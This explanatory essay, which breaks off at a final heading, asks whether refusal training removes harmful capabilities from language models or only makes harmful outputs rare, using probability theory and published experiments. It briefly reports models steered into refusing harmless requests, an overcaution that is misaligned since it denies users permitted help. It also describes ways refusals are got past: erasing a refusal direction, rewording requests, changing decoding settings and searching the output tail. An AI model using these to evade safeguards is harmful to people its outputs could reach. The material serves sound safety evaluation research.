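# Does refusal training remove harmful capabilities or only make harmful outputs rare?

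## Output distributions, refusal training and three meanings of removal

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that turns it into an assistant. The original body of writing covers subjects such as chemistry and computer security and includes malicious material, so a model that has only been through the first stage can often write instructions that its developer would not want to hand out. After refusal training, the same model declines most requests for them. The training may have removed the capability, by destroying whatever in the network made the harmful answers possible, or suppressed it, by leaving all that in place and making the answers improbable. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures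 in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) takes the common view among researchers that safety tuning usually suppresses harmful capabilities.

Whether a harmful capability is gone after refusal training depends partly on what "gone" means, and defining that precisely requires some probability. A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a request.

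### From tokens to completions

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) sets out. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that token i with logit z_i gets

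P(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole completion y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product of one factor per token:

P(y|x) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the t-th token of the completion and y_<t is everything before it. These products shrink fast. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 90%. The passage as a whole comes out at about 0.5%.

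The output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for every possible completion of the prompt. Anyone with access to the weights can compute the probability of a given completion by running it through the network and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. As completions get longer, the number of possible sequences soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*). That is too many to list, so in practice people learn about the distribution by drawing samples from it.

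The samples depend on the decoding settings, the rules that turn token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle it always gives the same text for the same prompt. That text need not be the model's most likely answer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the greedy path opens with a token at 99%, but the best token at each of the next 49 steps has a probability of only 1%. The whole passage has a probability of about 10^-98. Another passage, which opens with a 1% token and continues with 49 tokens at 99% each, has a probability of about 0.6%, but greedy decoding never produces it.

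Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, approaching greedy decoding as T approaches 0, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets all the others to zero and rescales what is left. Top-k does the same with a fixed number of tokens. Top-p can remove plausible continuations. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, found that GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 keeps only "Trump" and removes every other surname.

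### How developers train refusals

The simplest method is imitation. Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary questions and good answers, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the target text. For each pair, the training loss is −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over the target's tokens, so lowering the loss raises the probability of the refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) weights the refusal pairs by α and the ordinary ones by 1 − α; a larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making refusals about 5% of the training pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

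In training by reward, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. *RISA* (2026) traces the approach from reward functions fitted to people's choices between two outputs, through OpenAI's InstructGPT, which combined such rewards with imitation, to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from a reference model, to limit damage to the model's other behavior. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's practice. OpenAI first trained its reasoning model o3 to imitate examples that included worked reasoning about the safety policy, then used a reward that scored whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward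 to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a general answer that omits the dangerous detail can score well. So a recent model may respond to a doubtful request with something other than an apology, and an evaluator who only searches for apologies will misread the response.

### Harmful completions and tail mass

Somebody or something has to decide which outputs count as harmful. That is the judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and a harmful completion is an output that the chosen judge counts as giving the harmful content requested. Write J(x, y) = 1 when the judge says so. The total probability of all such completions is

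H(x) = Σ P(y|x), summed over every y with J(x, y) = 1.

This total is called the tail mass when it is small. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines it for outputs up to a fixed length and calls it harmful reachability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk. With a tail mass of 0.001, someone who repeats the same request will get a harmful answer about once in a thousand tries.

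Tail mass depends heavily on the sampling settings. Suppose that a model can open its reply in only two ways. The first, with probability 0.97, always leads to a refusal. The second, with probability 0.03, leads to a harmful answer one time in five. At temperature 1, the tail mass is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006. Greedy decoding always produces a refusal. Top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes the second opening, so the tail mass falls to zero with no change to the model. At temperature 2, the probability of the second opening rises to about 15%. Tail mass also depends on how the judge defines harm. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cutoff of 0.5 could not have lowered any tail mass and would probably have raised some.

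A tail mass therefore applies only to a specific model, request, decoding setting and judge, and it is hard to interpret if these aren't reported. A refusal under greedy decoding is a poor substitute for measuring tail mass, because Kapoor and colleagues found that models that all refuse under greedy decoding can have very different tail masses.

### Three things "the capability is gone" can mean

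People who say that a model has lost a harmful capability may be making any of these claims:

1. The model rarely produces harmful output.
2. Nobody can recover the capability at modest cost.
3. The model matches one that never saw the data.

The first claim is about the output distribution, and estimates of tail mass are the right evidence for it, provided that the test requests and settings resemble those in actual use. A company concerned mainly with ordinary customers making ordinary requests may need little more assurance than this. But a model can have a low tail mass and still contain everything required to produce the harmful answer.

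Supporting the second claim requires trying to recover the capability, for example with a short burst of further training, and reporting how much training it took. That amount has to be compared with what a model that never had the skill would need, because enough training can teach the skill from scratch. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) made this comparison with models trained on chess games and on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. Some models had learned a skill and then lost it to a removal procedure, while others had never been taught it. Molecule models that had never learned to close rings of atoms needed 4 to 11 times as many training tokens to acquire the skill as models that had once had it. In the chess models, gradient ascent, a removal method that runs training backwards to make the right answers less likely,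 left most of the skill in the weights. When ordinary training resumed, still without the examples that teach a player to answer a check, these models reached 0.81 to 0.91 on a measure of king safety within 12 steps, while models that had never had those examples moved by less than 0.03. Chess and molecules are very different from dangerous advice, and the ratios may not carry over to a large assistant.

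The third claim is about the data's influence, and testing it requires a retrained reference, meaning a model trained from the start without the data in question. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for this claim. Refusal training is unlikely to meet it, because a model that never saw the data tends to guess when asked about it, sometimes partly correctly, rather than refuse. Yoon and colleagues note that a blanket refusal can look like perfect forgetting on tests that measure overlap with the correct answer, even though it is nothing like the retrained reference's behaviour.

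A model can do better than another on the second claim and worse on the third, so the three claims do not run from weakest to strongest. *DETER* (2026) trained models of up to one billion parameters, with medical knowledge standing in for a dangerous subject. One method filtered the medical documents out of the training data. Another also filtered them out, but used some of them during the same training as a negative signal to suppress the subject. Medical knowledge was substantially harder to restore by fine-tuning in the models trained with the negative signal, so they did better on the second claim even though they had been trained on some of the medical documents. Conversely, a model can match a retrained reference perfectly and still have the capability, because the reference may have picked it up from the rest of its training data. Someone who cares about misuse should probably care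 most about the second claim, and someone with a legal duty to delete data about the third.

Much of the literature on unlearning doesn't distinguish between these aims, though surveys have begun to. *SoK* (2025) divides methods by whether they are intended for removal or suppression, and treats suppression as the more practical aim because full erasure is hard to guarantee. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stronger suppression alone does not necessarily mean better removal.

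### Why "the probability is not zero" proves nothing alone

The fact that a harmful answer still has some probability after refusal training doesn't show that the capability is still there, although one argument for suppression relies on this inference. Softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, because e raised to any finite power is positive. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string has some probability under every such model, including one that has learned nothing. Training doesn't push these probabilities to zero either. Hewitt and colleagues explain that the loss grows without limit as the probability of a word that occurs approaches zero, so models learn to spread a little probability over every word.

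A nonzero probability means little, since even a program that picks tokens at random gives one to every text. If it picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens, the probability of a specific 100-token text is (1/50,000)^100, or about 10^-470. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues work through a similar case with 32,000 tokens and a 71-token text, and get about 10^-320. With one more token, the computer rounds the result to zero. An exact zero can therefore come from rounding, or from top-p and top-k sampling, so it doesn't prove removal any more than a positive probability proves suppression.

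Harmful content can be worded in a vast number of ways, and tail mass is the total probability of all of them. For the uniform guesser, it is the share of all possible strings that the judge would count as harmful, which is minute because nearly all strings are gibberish. A refusal-trained model with a tail mass of one in ten thousand is so far above that level that luck cannot explain the difference, though a judge that wrongly flags one answer in ten thousand could.

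The size of the tail mass is informative when compared with a sensible baseline. Uniform guessing is too weak a baseline, since any decent model beats it by writing grammatical prose. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) built a better one for memorised books. It measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to 50-token passages from a book in its training data, and to passages from a book the same author published after training ended. Excluding quotations from older texts, the most probable passages in the unseen books had probabilities between 10^-27 and 10^-21. Probabilities above this baseline are evidence of memorisation, and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded it. Yet producing a passage with a probability of 10^-21 with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a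 thousand attempts per second. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted within 100,000 attempts. Very small probabilities can therefore reveal what a network contains even when sampling poses no practical risk, so evidence against the third claim may not be evidence against the first.

An evaluator first chooses which claim to test, then fixes the requests, decoding settings and judge. The evaluator counts harmful outputs in repeated samples and uses importance sampling to estimate the frequency of those too rare to count. The evaluator then extends these estimates from single requests to a whole deployment and tests for capability that sampling misses. The evaluator judges claims of unlearning last, because this requires all the earlier steps and usually a retrained reference model.

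## Why refusal training tends to lower probabilities

Reward training that penalizes drift from the starting model has an exact mathematical optimum, which is the starting model with the probabilities of its answers reweighted. At this optimum, harmful answers are rarer by an amount that the formula gives, but every answer the starting model could produce is still possible. Real training stops short of the optimum, often in ways that leave more of the harmful behavior in place.

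### The optimum of reward training

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to completion y of prompt x. Let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability under the reference model, usually the model as it stood when reward training began. The usual penalty for drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over every y.

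It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Developers then try to maximize

F(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(x,y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best π is. Define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Put this into F, and the π_ref terms cancel:

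F(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), which is always positive, and then rescales. A low reward therefore makes an answer less likely but doesn't reduce its probability to zero. Two harmful answers with the same reward keep the same ratio to each other. So if all harmful answers get the same reward, a model at this optimum gives them less often than the reference model, but in the same proportions.

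Suppose the reference model answers some request harmfully 30% of the time and refuses otherwise, and a refusal earns 10β more reward than a harmful answer. The odds of a harmful answer start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and training multiplies them by e^(−10), or about 4.5 × 10^-5. The probability of a harmful answer falls to about 2 × 10^-5, or one in roughly 51,000. A thousand samples from the trained model would have a 98% chance of containing no harmful answers.

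The tail mass falls steeply as the reward gap grows, from about 0.3% at a gap of 5β to about one in a billion at 20β. Developers can widen the gap relative to β by changing the reward, lowering β or training in several rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds, each using the previous round's result as the new reference, have the same optimum as a single round with penalty β/k. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero with a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum approaches a "filtered" model, which is the reference model with every failing answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. For any positive β, the failing answers keep some probability.

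This is only a weak reason to expect harmful answers to survive training. By the same formula, a model that matched π* on refusals but gave harmful answers no probability would score only about 2 × 10^-5 β below the optimum. By contrast, cutting harmful answers from 30% to almost nothing raises the average reward by about 3β. Once harmful answers are this rare, deleting them entirely barely changes the objective. The better reason to expect them to survive is the way training algorithms search for the optimum.

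### Why the pressure fades

Reward training learns from the model's own samples. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, the model writes some answers, and each answer moves the weights in proportion to

(r(x,y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x),

where b is a baseline such as the average reward and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would make the answer likelier. An answer that scores below the baseline becomes less likely. But Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that this happens directly only to answers that the model actually samples. The others can lose probability only indirectly, because other answers gain it or because the model generalizes from similar bad answers that it did sample.

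So as training makes harmful answers rarer, it has fewer of them to correct. In the example above, a model with a tail mass of 2 × 10^-5 that wrote 250 answers per training step would produce a harmful one about once in 200 steps.

Imitation has a similar problem. When the target is a refusal, the derivative of the loss with respect to a competing token's logit equals that token's probability, so a token at 30% is pushed down 15,000 times harder than one at 2 × 10^-5. In a toy model with two possible answers and plain gradient descent on their logits, the probability of the harmful answer eventually falls in inverse proportion to training time, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps. Training the toy model to maximize average reward gives the same result if there is no KL penalty.

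Direct Preference Optimization has the same optimum as penalized reward training but uses a different training method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it uses the formula for the optimal policy, π*, to turn the problem into a supervised loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model doesn't have to sample a bad output during training, but the results depend on the pairs. Zhao and colleagues warn that the method may not generalize to bad outputs that the dataset lacks or underrepresents.

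Zhao and colleagues' own remedy, RePULSe, goes looking for bad outputs. It trains a second language model alongside the main one, aimed at the distribution

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−λ r(x,y)),

where λ is a positive constant. This is the earlier reweighting with the sign reversed: it favors answers that score badly and that the main model still finds fairly likely. The second model proposes answers, importance weights correct for the difference between what it proposes and σ, and an extra loss lowers the main model's probability of those answers. Ordinary reward training continues at the same time.

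The researchers first tried this on DistilGPT2, a small model, with a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first but then made little more progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower probability, with almost the same average reward.

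They then trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step, so they gave its main model half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad outputs. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimized strings added to the prompt, although that test used only ten prompts.

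These results support the diagnosis fairly well, at small scale. In the larger experiments, the researchers counted an output as bad if its reward model score fell below a cutoff, so the same model provided both the training signal and the evaluation. They acknowledge that the cutoff was strict enough to miss some bad outputs. With a KL penalty, the policy with the highest return still gives bad outputs some probability, so RePULSe can reduce their probability below that level only by giving up some return.

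A lower tail mass from RePULSe also doesn't show that the harmful capability was removed. RePULSe's extra loss works by gradient ascent, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* found that this method left most of a chess skill in the weights.

### The first few tokens

Fading pressure also affects which part of an answer the training changes. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 and Gemma chat models and to their base models, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, according to a GPT-4 judge, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the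 rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making them start one. Qi and colleagues found signs that this had happened. They took harmful answers written by another model and measured, token by token, the KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and the base model's. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the two models made similar predictions.

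The formula for π* applies after any opening, because fixing the first few tokens just restricts the sum to answers that begin that way. Suppose the reference model, having started to comply, gives a harmful answer 75% of the time and otherwise backs out. With a reward gap of 10β, the odds of harm after that opening should fall from 3 to about 1.4 × 10^-4, so a model at the optimum would nearly always back out. If the chat models' later predictions have hardly changed, training has left far more harmful behavior after those openings than a model at the optimum would show.

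Qi and colleagues' explanation is that once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what comes after one. Imitating human-written answers doesn't teach it to refuse after a harmful opening either, because people don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then refuse.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why a model learns so little from the later tokens of a refusal. It assumes that after enough tokens of a refusal, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. Softmax probabilities that close to 1 barely respond to changes in the logits, so later tokens contribute little gradient. The paper shows that this holds for both imitation and Direct Preference Optimization. However, the assumption is stronger than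 the measurements support. On 256 harmful instructions, the base models' probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, for both refusals and harmful answers, but the researchers describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. This supports a weaker conclusion, that the model learns less from later tokens than from early ones but still learns something.

Refusal training doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues also trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This changed the models' predictions deeper into harmful text and often made the models more robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request before deciding how to answer. The effects of training spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision could make the reply more or less safe, though training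 had also made the reply itself somewhat safer. Much of this model's safety still depends on a decision made before the answer, and the model could still have the knowledge needed to write a harmful answer.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also change a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The best-known result of this kind is the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and found one direction in each that strongly influenced refusal. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests and produced unsafe answers. When they added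 it, the models refused harmless requests, in one case a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

This is strong evidence of suppression, because of how little the intervention contains. A direction is a list of several thousand numbers, and the same list works for every request. It couldn't hold the content of answers to a hundred different harmful requests, and the researchers did no further training on harmful examples. The content must have come from the model. (Steering of this kind is also useful to evaluators, as a way to build proposal models for importance sampling.)

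These results don't measure how capable a model is once its safeguards are off. A classifier marked the answers as unsafe, which doesn't mean that they were accurate or useful, and some of the requests, such as one for a defamatory article, needed little special knowledge. The effect also varied between models. On another set of 159 harmful behaviors, the share of answers that a classifier counted as successful ranged from 4% to 84% across six models with their default instructions.

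Follow-up work supports the basic finding but complicates it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* repeated the experiment in 2026 and got a partial effect. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and the model still refused no benign ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can each control refusal. The other found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), another group extracted separate directions for eleven categories of refusal and found that steering along any of them worked about equally well. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

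A general switch like this would be surprising if refusal training deleted knowledge topic by topic. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found considerable overlap between how models represent refusing to share something and not knowing it. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should refuse for safety, one that it should decline because it cannot know the answer, and a harmless counterpart to each. In six models, they measured how activations shifted between each refused prompt and its counterpart. At the layer where the safety and knowledge shifts agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The two shifts diverged more in later layers. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge,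 even for someone who can see part of its internal state.

Unlike these experiments, Lee and colleagues (2024) tracked harmful features through training, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used Direct Preference Optimization to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and found that the model still had the features behind toxic text but had learned to bypass them. This is a useful precedent but little more, because GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards and toxicity is more a matter of style than knowledge.

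### The support-preserving argument

Some researchers have tried to reach a similar conclusion through theory alone. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues proved, within their own framework, that if a behavior keeps any positive probability, some prompt can bring it out. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay apply a related idea to training combined with safety filters. They call training "support-preserving" if every answer that was possible before it is still possible afterwards. They argue that such training leaves harmful answers with some probability, which a filter with limited access to the model may be unable to remove.

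The first half of the argument is true but nearly trivial. The theorem assumes that training multiplies the probability of harmful answers by a positive number, and concludes that their total probability stays positive. Softmax gives every text some probability, so the conclusion holds even for a model that never learned the harmful content. The theorem therefore can't be used to show whether training suppressed a harmful capability or removed it.

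The second half guarantees a positive floor on the rate of harm for any fixed number of queries, but the floor may be extremely low. A filter that recognizes harm perfectly but has to return one of q samples fails only if all q are harmful, which has probability H(x)^q. With a tail mass of 0.001 and four samples, that's one in a trillion. If the filter can return a stock refusal instead, it needn't fail at all. Dutt and colleagues have further theorems in which cryptography hides the harmful feature from the filter. These show that hard cases exist, but give little indication of how often a real model and filter would encounter one.

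The floors in their experiments were much higher. They put several kinds of filter around existing models, let each filter query the model up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt, and measured how often the selected answer was harmful. With the simplest filter, the rate for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%.

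The judge may have counted harmless answers as harmful, because it looked for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions and exploit terminology, and for phrases typical of refusals. Many of the prompts were cybersecurity questions with an educational framing, and a responsible answer could contain the same vocabulary. If the judge flags every substantive answer to a prompt, resampling won't help, and the rate will level off above zero even if none of the answers is harmful. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used heuristics instead of human evaluation. The rates were also still falling slightly at 64 queries. And the experiment varied the filters, not the training, so it can't show what training did to the models' capabilities.

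The case for suppression is much stronger without this argument. The evidence for suppression is how large the remaining probabilities are, how little training changes the later parts of an answer, and what happens when researchers intervene inside the network.

### What the theory leaves open

The formula for π* describes an ideal that real training may not approach. It assumes that the probability of every answer can be adjusted freely, but a network has to produce all of these probabilities from one set of weights. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the ideal distribution, a weak KL penalty tends to make it concentrate on a few high-scoring answers instead of keeping the original variety. Something like this seems to happen in training for reasoning. Models become more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but given many attempts they sometimes solve fewer problems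 than the base model does. Such training can therefore make a capability harder to reach by sampling than π* would suggest. We can't tell from the number of solved problems whether it also removes the capability from the weights.

A lot of training has no KL penalty. Imitation doesn't include one, and Dymetman notes that some recent recipes for reasoning models drop it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of reward training that allows for errors in the reward. In that model, the share of bad outputs can reach 0 or 1 without a penalty, but any positive penalty weight β keeps it somewhere in between. A real softmax model can't reach exactly zero. Without a penalty, though, there is no particular level at which the decline should stop, and it slows only because the training pressure fades.

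Refusal training can also damage capabilities, at least as tests measure them. Son and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Safety training followed by knowledge training gave high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general capability and factual accuracy. The reverse order preserved both. A training sequence that accidentally damages ordinary skills could presumably damage harmful ones too.

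Son and colleagues suggest that the safety training broadly suppressed the models' responses, so even this might be suppression. A model that won't answer an exam question scores as badly as one that has forgotten the answer. Harmful skills also overlap with harmless ones. Much of the chemistry behind a dangerous answer is also useful for homework, and training that rewards good homework help probably preserves it. Heavy enough refusal training could still overwrite it, and trying to recover the skill would show whether it has.

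## Choosing the requests, decoding settings and judge

The choice of requests, decoding settings or judge can change the measured tail mass by a factor of ten or more for the same model.

### Requests

Models give harmful answers more often on some public test sets than on others. Hajra and colleagues took 100 requests from each of four sets and sampled 16 answers to each request. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open chat model, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer ranged from 49% on AdvBench to 82% on MaliciousInstruct. For Llama 2 7B, it ranged from 9% to 31%.

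Requests within a set also differ in tail mass. With 64 samples per request, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 75% of the AdvBench requests. If every request had the same tail mass, the 49% figure would put it at about 4%, and 64 samples should have produced harmful answers to 93% of them. So some requests probably have tail masses far below 4% and others well above it, and an average over the set describes few of them well.

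The wording of the requests matters even more. Kapoor and colleagues measured harmful reachability on 100 requests. With the original wording, it was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.004 for two Qwen models. When they put each request into 18 standard framings and kept the highest value, it rose to 0.144 for Llama and about 0.91 for the Qwen models. A tail mass measured on plainly worded requests is therefore a poor estimate of how reachable harmful outputs are for people who are prepared to reword their requests.

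The subject of a request affects what a harmful answer can show about capability. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used 440 requests in 44 categories, including hate speech, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. A model needs no special knowledge to write an insult, so an insulting answer shows only that the model failed to refuse. To find out whether training removed dangerous knowledge, an evaluator needs requests that a model without that knowledge couldn't answer.

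### Decoding settings

Take again a model that opens with a refusal with probability 0.97 and in some other way with probability 0.03, but suppose now that half of the replies with the other opening turn out harmful. Treat each opening as a single token. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at T = 0.5 the other opening has a probability of 0.03² / (0.97² + 0.03²), or about 0.001. If the later tokens keep the same probabilities, the tail mass under four settings is:

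| Setting | Probability of the other opening | Tail mass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The highest and lowest nonzero values differ by a factor of more than 150. The result also depends on how the 0.03 is distributed. If it is spread evenly over 30 tokens instead of sitting on one, the tail mass at temperature 2 is about 0.25. With top-p sampling, the tail mass in the single-token version jumps from zero to the full 0.015 once p exceeds 0.97.

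Stricter decoding settings don't always lower the tail mass. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that top-p and similar methods divide the probabilities of the tokens they keep by a total that varies from step to step, so cutting unlikely tokens can make some complete answers more likely. Suppose a model starts to comply 10% of the time, then continues harmfully with probability 0.96 and backs out with probability 0.04. Plain sampling gives a tail mass of 0.096. Top-p at 0.95 keeps both openings but removes the chance of backing out, which raises the tail mass to 0.1. A low temperature can have a similar effect on requests that a model usually answers. If a single token choice leads to harm 60% of the time, temperature 0.5 raises that to 69%.

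Measurements on real models are mixed. Fraser and colleagues tested small Llama and Mistral models, along with versions fine-tuned on harmless data, at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The Llama-based models gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7, although the ranges across training runs overlapped. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. But at 0.7 they also used min-p sampling, which drops every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. In the worked example, min-p would remove the other opening. Their comparison therefore can't show how many rare harmful answers plain sampling at 0.7 would have found. Repeated runs on a single model also varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions.

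Some measurement methods have decoding choices built in. Kapoor and colleagues followed at most two tokens at each of eight steps and left out all others, so their figures are more useful for comparing models and requests than for estimating what a user would see. As a check, they sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and framing and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between these results and their measure was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model.

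A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix the decoding settings. In the worked example, setting top-p to 0.95 completely prevents harmful answers to that request without any retraining, as long as customers can't change the setting. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can turn top-p off and restore the whole tail. (Top-p can hide leakage from a supposedly unlearned model in the same way.) Evaluations of open-weight models should therefore at least include plain sampling, whatever settings the developer recommends.

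### Searching the tail

Hajra and colleagues varied the number of samples and the decoding settings for Qwen2.5-7B. With plain sampling, the share of AdvBench requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 49% with 16 samples to 75% with 64 and 98% with 1,024. At 64 samples, the share rose with temperature and with top-p on all four request sets.

Judge errors could inflate the figures for 1,024 samples. Even if a model never gave a harmful answer, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200 would report at least one success on 99% of requests.

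Drawing that many full answers also takes a lot of compute, and most of them are near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues propose a staged search that starts 1,024 answers and stops each after 64 tokens. It then keeps 256 fragments that are fairly probable and differ in meaning, as measured by distances between the model's internal representations. It extends these by another 64 tokens, keeps 64 of them and completes those. On Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-14B, this took 8–29% of the time needed for 1,024 full answers. Across four models and four request sets, it found harmful answers to 96% of requests on average, compared with 70% for 64 plain samples. Increasing diversity helped up to a point, but beyond that the text became incoherent and the success rate fell.

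The staged search finds failures efficiently, but it doesn't measure tail mass because it is designed to favor unusual answers. The harmful share of its final 64 answers therefore isn't the share that a user would encounter.

Developers can use the harmful answers that the staged search finds as training data. Hajra and colleagues retrained a model with harmful answers as examples to avoid and refusals as examples to prefer, then drew 64 plain samples per request. Before retraining, 75% of requests produced at least one harmful answer. Retraining on answers from the staged search cut this to 24%, compared with 36% for answers from plain sampling and 41% for answers from diverse beam search, an older method of generating several dissimilar texts. A more varied sample of the tail evidently makes better training material. The experiment didn't test whether the model could still produce harmful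 answers to the requests for which none appeared in the 64 samples.

### How judges go wrong

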